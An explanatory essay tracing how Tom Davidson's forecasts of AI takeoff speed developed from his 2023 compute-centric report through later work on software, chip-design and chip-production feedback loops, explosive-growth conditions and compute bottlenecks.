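# How Tom Davidson's views on AI takeoff speed developed after his 2023 report

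## The starting point: Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from partly replacing human cognitive work to fully replacing it, and then far surpassing it. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Some writers expect it to take days or months, while others expect many years. A fast takeoff leaves little time between the first clear signs of danger and the arrival of systems that could cause a catastrophe. It also makes one company or government more likely to end up far ahead of all others.

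According to his Forethought staff profile, Tom Davidson was a senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Davidson (2023) wrote *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* while at Open Philanthropy. In it, he asked how many years would pass between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate all of them.

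A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, which includes a plumber's diagnosis but not the physical repair. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing the task to AI and could rearrange their work to do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI that can perform a task can automate it only if there is also enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace every human doing it.

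Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, a single success such as self-driving cars could mark the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Automating 20% would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, because half of the world's output of about $100 trillion goes to labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. He estimated that AI at the time could automate less than 1%.

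All of this concerns what AI could do. Regulation, caution and slow adoption might delay its actual impact for years, and Davidson thought the speed of that impact was probably more important but harder to forecast. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson instead concentrated on the period leading up to human-level AI, because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to begin then.

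### From computing power to automation

The model's currency is effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Computing power comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. If better algorithms let a developer train the same AI with a tenth of the operations, each FLOP does the work of ten. For the largest training run in the world,

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

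so the growth rates of the three factors add up. "Software" here means ideas and algorithms for training AI. Davidson's later work uses the word for every source of AI progress other than more computing power, which takes in data, fine-tuning and tools built around a model. The 2023 model leaves data out.

Davidson built on *Bio Anchors*, a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with biological systems to estimate how much compute training AGI (artificial general intelligence) would take. He defines AGI as AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median estimate of the compute needed to train it was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

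Takeoff speed depends on how much of that distance lies between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten), though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He admits in the summary that Open Philanthropy published that the evidence is thin. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and from the difference in ability he guessed that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap, or about five OOMs. A comparison with human brains gave him an estimate of two OOMs. A 10% larger brain goes with roughly five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120, an extrapolation he calls heroic. An AI model ten times as large might need a hundred times as much training compute.

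A reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, objected to combining such figures. The reviewer argued that the brain comparisons ignore how unevenly AI's abilities vary across tasks, so they can only give a lower bound, and that when there are several lower bounds, it is sensible to use the largest. That would widen the gap and lengthen the takeoff. Davidson does label the brain comparisons low-end estimates in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, but his overall figure of four is still between them and the higher estimates.

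Davidson also estimated how quickly AI would cross this gap. He expected companies and governments to "wake up" and start investing heavily once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. The quickest gain would come from giving one training run a larger share of the world's AI chips. He guessed that this share could triple every year until it reached a ceiling. After that, global spending on chips would double about every three years while chips and algorithms kept improving. In a simple version of the model with human effort alone, effective compute grows by about half an OOM a year, so crossing four OOMs takes eight years.

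Automation shortens this. If AI takes over half the tasks in chip design or algorithm research, the human staff can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. Output can rise further because AI can do far more of its own half, but the human half eventually limits the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about the strength of that bottleneck, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The extra research raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks, and that speeds up research again.

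A toy calculation in the report's notes illustrates the size of this effect. Let x be the share of tasks AI cannot yet do, and let it fall at speed 1/x, so that progress quickens as the human share shrinks. Going from 20% to 100% automation means x falls from 0.8 to 0, which takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units of time. At a constant speed of 1, it would take 0.8 units. Automation therefore makes the transition 2.5 times faster, and the detailed simulations gave about the same ratio.

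The research group Epoch AI wrote the code for the detailed version, the Full Takeoff Model, and put it online in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Visitors to the website can enter their own assumptions and see how the forecast changes.

### About three years, with wide margins

With Davidson's best guess for every input, takeoff takes about five years. Epoch AI also ran 10,000 simulations that drew each input at random from a range, and the median takeoff was about three years. Part of the drop comes from the gap, whose median in these runs was 3.3 OOMs instead of four, because the gap can't be wide if AGI is fairly easy to train. The rest comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. In that case, AI is already speeding up its own development by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

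Davidson then adjusted the results by eye. The table gives the years from 20% to 100%.

| Percentile | Simulations, whole economy | Davidson's view, whole economy | Davidson's view, software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 25 |

Davidson gave a somewhat more than 20% chance to a takeoff of under a year and a 20% chance to one of more than ten years. Both probabilities are higher than his model's. He raised the first to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities, which the model cannot represent. He put about 6% on a jump near the human range equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. He raised the second to allow for delays in deploying AI, gathering data and moving people to new work. He described the probabilities as "massively in flux".

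The report's takeoff estimates also depend heavily on how much compute is needed to train AGI. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years.

Davidson's forecast doesn't require a sudden leap. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

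Davidson gave less attention to what would follow full automation, but he expected to get from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. He thought AGI would multiply the labour going into algorithm research more than tenfold. He estimated that algorithms were already doubling in efficiency roughly once a year (his model started from a deliberately conservative 2.5 years per doubling), so the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less.

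### Returns to research and the software-only singularity

How long such acceleration could last depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Davidson based his treatment of this on semi-endogenous growth models from economics, which assume that progress depends on research effort and that ideas get harder to find. The parameter r is the number of times a technology doubles each time the cumulative research put into it doubles.

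Suppose a field has had 1,000 researcher-years of work so far. If r is 2, the next 1,000 make the technology four times as good, which is two doublings. If r is 0.5, they produce half a doubling, an improvement of about 41%.

For hardware, *Takeoff speeds report* gives an r of 5.2. This is the growth rate of FLOP per dollar for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, about 28% a year, divided by the growth rate of cumulative research spending on semiconductors, 5.4% a year. Other periods gave values from 4.3 to 7.1.

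Davidson settled on 1.25 for software, where the data were much worse. He had little to measure effort with beyond counts of people publishing machine-learning papers, adjusted for salaries. The best study of results he knew of, by OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. He assumed that the algorithms for training AGI would improve more slowly, halving the compute needed every 2.5 years. If he had used the 16-month figure with the same estimate of effort, r would have been nearly twice as high. The software value therefore partly reflects his caution, and he returned to it in 2025.

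Once AI does the research, algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas have also become harder to find, so the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If r is 1.25, that factor is 1.74. The workforce has grown by more than the workload, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before it. If r is 0.8, the factor is 2.38 and each doubling takes about 19% longer, so progress dwindles unless more chips arrive.

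Davidson called the accelerating case a "software-only singularity". His later work calls it a software intelligence explosion, meaning fast, accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the later work, the AI that would trigger it is called ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), which is AI that can do all the work of human AI researchers. In 2023 the trigger was AGI, a more demanding condition because an AI could replace every AI researcher and still be unable to replace every lawyer.

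In the summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson put the probability of a software-only singularity at about 65%. He expected it to be temporary, raising AI's total cognitive output by several orders of magnitude before it ended. An r of 1.25 does not by itself justify more confidence, because it describes past research by humans, and software might have become much harder to improve by the time AGI arrived. Progress might also stall for lack of computing power to test new ideas, or because training runs take months. The high r for hardware does not make this scenario more likely, because the scenario allows no new chips. Davidson worked out the feedback loops through chips separately in 2025.

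The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also objected that progress can only keep accelerating like this if the delay between finding an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero too, and that the model does not represent such delays. Davidson did not expect them to be long in AI research, because it has no customers to win over and is less regulated than most industries. Short delays are plausible for office routines, but less obviously so for a training run.

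### How the model spreads tasks over compute

A more basic criticism concerns the link between compute and automation. Davidson's inputs set the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and 100% of tasks. The code uses a set formula to fill in the requirements for all other percentages. Below 20%, the formula still depends on the gap between the two inputs, so a wider gap also spreads out the compute requirements for the easier tasks.

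As a result, raising the requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones. Suppose someone comes to believe that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32. The gap grows from four OOMs to seven. In the code, the requirement for 5% of tasks then falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, about a twelvefold drop. The "wake-up" at 6% and the surge of investment that comes with it arrive about two and a half years earlier. But learning that the hardest work is harder than expected is no reason to think the easiest work is easier. Rewriting the code to keep the requirements below 20% unchanged lengthens takeoff in this example from 8.6 years to about 11.

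Davidson replies that if tasks lie close together above the 20% mark, one should expect them, other things equal, to lie closer together below it. This is a reasonable default, but it does not justify the particular curve in the code. Davidson expected the stretch from about 1% to 20% to be roughly as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%, or longer, but the formula makes it less than half as long.

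The same problem affects one of his more general conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. He reasons that a wide gap means useful AI arrives early enough to speed up research. But whatever makes the later tasks slow to automate might also make AI a poor substitute for human researchers, and then AGI could come later. The model can't be used to determine which would happen, because it treats the gap as independent of the other inputs.

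These objections weaken the three-year estimate and what Davidson inferred from it about timelines, but not his estimate of r, which he based on research effort and its results without assuming anything about the order in which AI automates tasks.

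## Three feedback loops: software, chip design and chip production

In 2023 Davidson asked whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, March 2025) argues that if this software loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, one might still happen because AI could also design better chips and build more of them. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as very fast progress in AI's capabilities caused by AI improving AI, but sets no threshold for "very fast". Progress can qualify without continuing to accelerate, because replacing human researchers might produce a single large speed-up.

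The 2023 report measured the transition by the share of tasks AI could perform. In their paper, Davidson and his co-authors instead compare how much 1% more AI researchers would speed up AI progress with how much 1% more human researchers would. The transition begins when the AI figure passes a tenth of the human one and ends when it passes nine tenths. They think the transition could take anywhere from months to decades, and that AI progress might end up twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

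### What AI would automate, and how long each loop takes

In the software loop, AI does the work of all the researchers and engineers at AI developers such as OpenAI. This produces better AI, which then does better research. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after training take much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI does all the research and design work of the semiconductor industry, including the work done at Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but the new chips make little difference until there are many of them. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year, which suggests that printing as many new chips as already exist would take about 12 months.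 A developer could get enough new chips for one large training run sooner.

The chip production loop also needs robots to mine and transport raw materials and to build and run the chip factories. A new factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then chip production. Software research comes first because it is entirely virtual, and AI developers can record their own staff at work and generate the training data they need. Chip design comes second because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies other than the AI developers, and checking an idea often takes a physical experiment. Production comes last because it involves a huge variety of physical tasks and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

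Some improvements in the middle loop are slower than this suggests. In the comments on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a reader pointed out that improvements at ASML often require new factories, so they must take longer than the months the paper allows for chip technology. The authors agreed. In an appendix, they acknowledge that each loop has slower parts, but argue that these contribute little to progress and that AI will shorten the delays as it improves. The first argument holds for basic materials science but not for ASML, whose research they count among the larger sources of progress in chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats hardware improvements in general as dependent on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, and focuses on software partly for that reason.

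### The chance that each loop accelerates

As in the 2023 report, a loop accelerates if its r is above 1. A companion note by the same three authors, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), illustrates this with human population growth. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people grew more food, but they also came up with better ways of farming, so each doubling took less time than the last. The note predicts that any such acceleration will eventually end, because r falls below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits.

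For software, they estimate that r is around 1 or slightly higher, and that the loop has about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself. Their central estimate of r, 1.2, comes from a separate estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6.

For chip technology, they start from the 2023 report's r of about 5, which counts every input to hardware research, including equipment. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, doubling only the thinking gives an r of about 3. But better chips also let developers train more capable models, as well as run more copies of existing ones, which might raise r to about 6. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries have been made, and somewhat further because experts say current chipmaking methods are approaching fundamental limits. They still think r is comfortably above 1.

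They nevertheless put the chance of acceleration at only about 65%, which is surprisingly low given a central estimate near 4. They call the 65% figure very rough and don't derive it from a distribution. Such a low probability makes sense only if they think the whole chain of adjustments could be badly wrong.

The estimated chance of acceleration from chip production is about 80%, and the argument for it needs less data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output doubles when input does. If the robots also improve robot technology even slightly, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials reduce these gains, but historically innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Both the argument and the 80% assume robots that can do every job in the supply chain. All three percentages also leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall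 chance of acceleration is lower.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance it accelerates alone | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (months) | ~50% | ~12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | Updating factories and printing new chips (many months) | ~65% | ~6 OOMs |
| Chip production | Building factories (years) | ~80% | ~5 OOMs, plus ~9 with space-based solar power |

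The last column is the distance to effective limits, beyond which a technology can hardly be improved. The software figure, which is 12 in the body of the paper and 13 in the summary, compares AI's learning with a human's and then allows for improvement beyond the brain. For chip technology, the limit is how much computation can be done per joule. Current methods might give another two OOMs, and approaching Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing, would bring the total to six. For production, the limit is the energy available to run the chips, either on Earth or by capturing all the sun's output.

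A commenter on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* pointed out that these numbers are not equally reliable, since the sun's output is known almost exactly while the estimates for software and chip technology are very speculative. Another objection was to how the paper divides hardware progress between chip technology and chip production. Chips currently cost developers more than the electricity to run them, so cheaper manufacturing would ordinarily count as better chip technology, but it doesn't show up in computation per joule. The authors accepted both points. The combined limit is unaffected by the second, because it depends only on the intelligence gained per operation, the number of operations per joule and the number of joules available.

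### How the loops combine

The authors expect earlier loops to keep running when later ones start, so the three loops give three types of intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology intelligence explosion combines the software and chip design loops, and a full-stack intelligence explosion also includes chip production.

Davidson and colleagues add up the values of r to find out whether a combination of feedback loops accelerates. Software with an r of 0.7 and chip technology with an r of 0.6 would each slow down alone, but together they have an r of 1.3 and accelerate. Better software and better chips each increase the amount of research that the other can do.

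This should make the combinations much more likely to accelerate than the separate loops, but the authors' estimates rise only moderately, to about 75% for AI-technology and 90% for full-stack. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of software and chip technology accelerates would already be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 83%, and including production would raise it to about 97%. The authors' figures are lower because they expect the loops to succeed or fail together. If more computing power adds little intelligence, both chip loops are weak. If more intelligence adds little to research, perhaps because experiments are the main constraint, all three loops are weak. This correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely.

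Each additional feedback loop also increases the room for growth. A software explosion could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), an AI-technology explosion by about 18, and a full-stack explosion by about 23, or 32 if it used all the sun's energy. The paper counts a jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as about three OOMs.

They also consider how fast progress could eventually get. Effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase took three years. If it doubled every day, the same increase would take ten days, about 100 times faster. They cite fruit flies as evidence that this is physically possible, because a pair could become about 200 adults, each with a brain, in eight days. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can, so the comparison shows only that some computing matter can copy itself that quickly.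 The paper calls this rate a theoretical limit, but the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that it is a lower bound on the top speed.

### Gradual, bumpy or rapid

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible.

In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate AI progress, which speeds up only once robots are building chip factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because chip production involves long delays. Since the limits are far away, progress can keep accelerating until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

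In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion is fast but runs out after about three orders of magnitude. Progress then slows until better chips and more factories set off a second explosion, which starts more slowly but eventually becomes extremely fast too.

The rapid scenario begins with a software explosion of six or more orders of magnitude over months. The resulting AI is good enough at engineering to shorten the delays in chip design and factory construction, so the later explosions begin before software progress noticeably slows.

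Most earlier writing had assumed something like the rapid scenario, and the authors say there has been little strategic thinking about the other two. They consider Bostrom's idea of a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training takes months and chips are limited. They note that takeoff in Davidson's 2023 model lasts months even with very aggressive assumptions. Although the 2025 paper allows for much slower explosions, it doesn't predict a slower takeoff overall.

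### Who would hold power

Each type of explosion depends on different resources, and those who own the resources gain power.

| Type of explosion | Who controls it | Countries likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The US | Potentially very high |
| AI-technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | The US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower |
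| Full-stack | The same owners, chip suppliers and much of heavy industry | The US and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

During a software explosion, whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can pull ahead without anyone else's cooperation. Most AI chips are in the US, and most leading developers are American. If the explosion is large enough, a single company could end up far ahead of all others. Davidson and his co-authors warn that the company's leaders might use AI to stage a coup.

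An AI-technology explosion can't continue without the semiconductor supply chain, which gives companies in several allied countries some influence over it. A full-stack explosion needs mines, power stations and construction on an enormous scale, which favours countries with strong industry and permissive regulation. The authors think authoritarian governments may have an advantage, partly because they can make their citizens save and invest more.

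This reasoning is most convincing when an explosion is the first of its kind. In the rapid scenario, the company or government that wins the software explosion would enter the next stage with far better AI than its suppliers. It might be able to design around them or build its own supply chain. The broad distribution of power in the last row of the table therefore depends on the software explosion being small or not happening.

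### The condition for explosive growth

The rule for adding up r came from mathematical work that was still unpublished in March 2025. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a formal version in 2026 in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that models the whole economy. The new model allows AI to do part of the work in each field, whereas the 2025 papers mostly cover what happens after AI has taken over all the work in a loop.

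In the technological feedback loop, progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. In the economic feedback loop, a richer economy pays for more research. If the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

The parameter d measures the strength of diminishing returns in a field. Each time the technology doubles, the research effort needed to keep it growing at the same percentage rate is multiplied by 2^d. Davidson's earlier parameter r is 1/d. The model uses a d of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the wider economy, so after each doubling, software research needs about twice the effort, hardware research about 15% more, and research in the wider economy more than eight times as much. The hardware and wider-economy figures come from *Are Ideas Getting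 Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which documented rising research effort and sharply falling research productivity across many industries.

Now suppose AI performs a fraction f of the research in a field. If AI's total research capacity rises by 1%, research effort in that field rises by f%, and its technology eventually improves by f/d%. AI's capacity depends on software multiplied by hardware, so the two improvements add up. The technological loop explodes if they come to more than the original 1%:

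f(software)/1 + f(hardware)/0.2 > 1

Automating all software research and no hardware research gives exactly 1, which reaches the threshold without crossing it. Automating only hardware research reaches the threshold at 20%, because 0.2/0.2 is also 1, and anything more crosses it. If AI does 17% of both, the sum is 0.17 + 0.85 = 1.02, which just crosses the threshold.

According to the model, automating 13% of the work everywhere is also enough, but not through the technological loop alone. Research in the wider economy adds only 0.13/3.1, or 0.04, which brings that loop's total to 0.82, and the economic loop supplies the rest.

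The result for software depends heavily on d being exactly 1. With the r of 1.2 that Davidson was using in 2025, d is 0.83, and automating 83% of software research would be enough for an explosion. With an r of 0.8, even full automation would fall well short. The uncertainty about r covers both values, so it's unclear from the model whether software could explode alone. A more robust finding is that automating a little hardware research as well makes a big difference, because diminishing returns in hardware have been so mild. At an r of 0.8 for software, automating 5% of hardware research as well would make up the shortfall.

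Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, it produced a singularity within six years, meaning a point at which the equations give infinite growth. Real growth would run into physical limits before that point.

The explosion condition doesn't determine how soon an explosion would happen. Suppose a single technology's growth rate is proportional to its own level raised to a small power e, which measures how far feedback outruns diminishing returns. If the technology starts out growing at 50% a year, it reaches infinity after 1/(0.5e) years, which is 10 years if e is 0.2 but 200 years if e is 0.01. An economy could be past the threshold for decades without anyone noticing much. Timing is also why software can still matter most in the near term, even though the condition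 makes hardware look so powerful. A new algorithm can be in use within months, but a new chip factory takes longer.

The 13% threshold is well below the 20% at which takeoff began in the 2023 report. Much of the difference comes from how the two models treat bottlenecks. The arithmetic above lets AI's contribution to research grow without limit even if it does only 13% of the tasks. Under Davidson's best guess in 2023, automating 13% of tasks could never raise research output by more than about half, since people would still have to do the rest. The 2026 paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. An explosion then depends on how quickly the automated share is rising, and reaching 13% and stopping there would not set one off.

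Delays are a more serious problem for the singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a Forethought paper from August 2026, shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. This makes a singularity harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and a reviewer had raised the same point about the 2023 report. If training a better model always takes at least a week, there can only be about 50 rounds of improvement in a year, each with a finite gain. Progress could still be faster than exponential, which the paper says earlier work has neglected, and those rounds might be enough to transform the world. But the six-year result would then describe when growth becomes extremely fast in a model without that constraint, not when it would become infinite.

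## Whether software progress alone could accelerate: the argument with Daniel Eth

Davidson and Daniel Eth examined the software loop by itself in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published in the same month as the paper on the three loops. They assumed no new chips after ASARA arrives, which is unrealistic but isolates the effect of software progress. The question also matters for policy, because many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or setting thresholds for training compute, and rapid software progress would soon make those thresholds obsolete.

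### The jump when AI takes over research

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that a developer able to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected that by the time ASARA arrives, the copies would do as much thinking as millions of top researchers. When they wrote, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide were researching AI software, and very few worked on the most advanced systems.

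This assumes that a copy gets as much done as a person in the same time. But the first ASARA might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency improvements to shrink this gap soon afterwards. They roughly estimate, without deriving the figure, that software efficiency might go from doubling about every six months to doubling every month or two. That is three to six times as fast, a much smaller increase than the one in research labour.

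### A toy model of what follows

Progress could then accelerate or slow down. To illustrate both, Eth and Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its papers make AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more researchers. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months.

Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

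Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers. The second takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes 4.5 papers and just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into eight months, though real software would reach its limits first.

The number r is how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. If r is exactly 1, each software doubling needs twice as many papers as the last and always takes two months.

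Software could improve dramatically even if each doubling took longer than the last. If the first doubling after ASARA takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about thirtyfold within a year. Eth and Davidson think that is roughly how much the capacity of leading AI systems had been growing each year from software and hardware combined. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

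### What past progress implies about r

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson first looked at how quickly software had been improving. Davidson already knew in 2023 that efficiency in image recognition had doubled every 16 months. OpenAI had also found doublings every four to six months in machine translation, every four months in Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, but these analyses were rougher and covered shorter periods. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, though this partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models, because they expected ASARA to be built from them, and settled on a doubling time of six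 months.

They base their estimates of r mainly on *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), an Epoch AI paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, except for chess.

| Field | Growth in efficiency | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
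| Logic problem solvers | Doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 55% a year | 0.8 | Standard error of 0.15 |

Chess has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They converted its playing strength into efficiency, measured research effort by the number of tests run on it each day, and then looked for the value of r that best fit both series. The fitted value was a third of the 2.4 they would have got by simply dividing one growth rate by the other. Even so, the data can't rule out an r of 1. And because the input is tests rather than people, the result doesn't show how much adding researchers would help if the number of tests stayed fixed.

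In the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement for the whole period, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. This was too little data to fit a model in the usual way, so they began with a wide range of possible values, from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it using that one observation. Some of the weakest evidence is for the problem solvers, which search for ways to make a logical formula true and have the highest r in the table. Erdil and colleagues inferred the solvers' rate of improvement from a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware had doubled every two years.

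*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its default of 1.25 on these results. Davidson chose the same value in 2023 by a different method.

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the five fields, and preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models. Fine-tuning, tools built around a model and faster ways of running it multiply the gains from better training, and Eth and Davidson think including these might raise r by up to a factor of two. Including the value of new capabilities, much of which efficiency measures leave out, might double r again. With these adjustments, they estimate that r is between about 1 and 4.

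But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress may have come from running more experiments, and that part wouldn't continue on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Eth therefore lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

Both the increases and the cut are guesses, and they affect the answer as much as the data do. Halving the 1.4 for computer vision without raising it first would give 0.7, and progress would slow down. Eth and Davidson conclude only that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it. Because r falls as software nears its limits, an explosion is more likely if ASARA arrives early.

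### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, and tests need chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a post for Epoch AI that this could end a software explosion almost as soon as it began. Davidson reconstructs their argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with a standard formula from economics:

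Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour and α is the weight given to computing power. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, fixed computing power caps the speed of progress, however much research labour is added. With equal weights, the cap is 2^(1/|ρ|) times the current speed.

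Erdil and Barnett cited an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about six times the current speed. Other economic estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times that speed. Diminishing returns would slow progress as it neared the ceiling.

Davidson doubts that results from factories apply well to AI research. The studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

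He also thinks the ceilings are too low. A ceiling below 10 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't improve algorithms ten times as fast as people do, even though they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the code. He bases this judgement on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could still insist that the ceiling is low.

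Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that where it falls in that range hardly matters early in an explosion. But under the formula, a thousand times as much research labour makes progress about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. With 100,000 times as much labour, the figures are 20 and 316.

Even if limited computing power doesn't put a ceiling on progress, it still slows it. If ρ is 0 and researchers and computing power have equal weight, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, which in effect halves r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives computing power two thirds of the weight, which cuts the effective returns by about a factor of three, to below 1.

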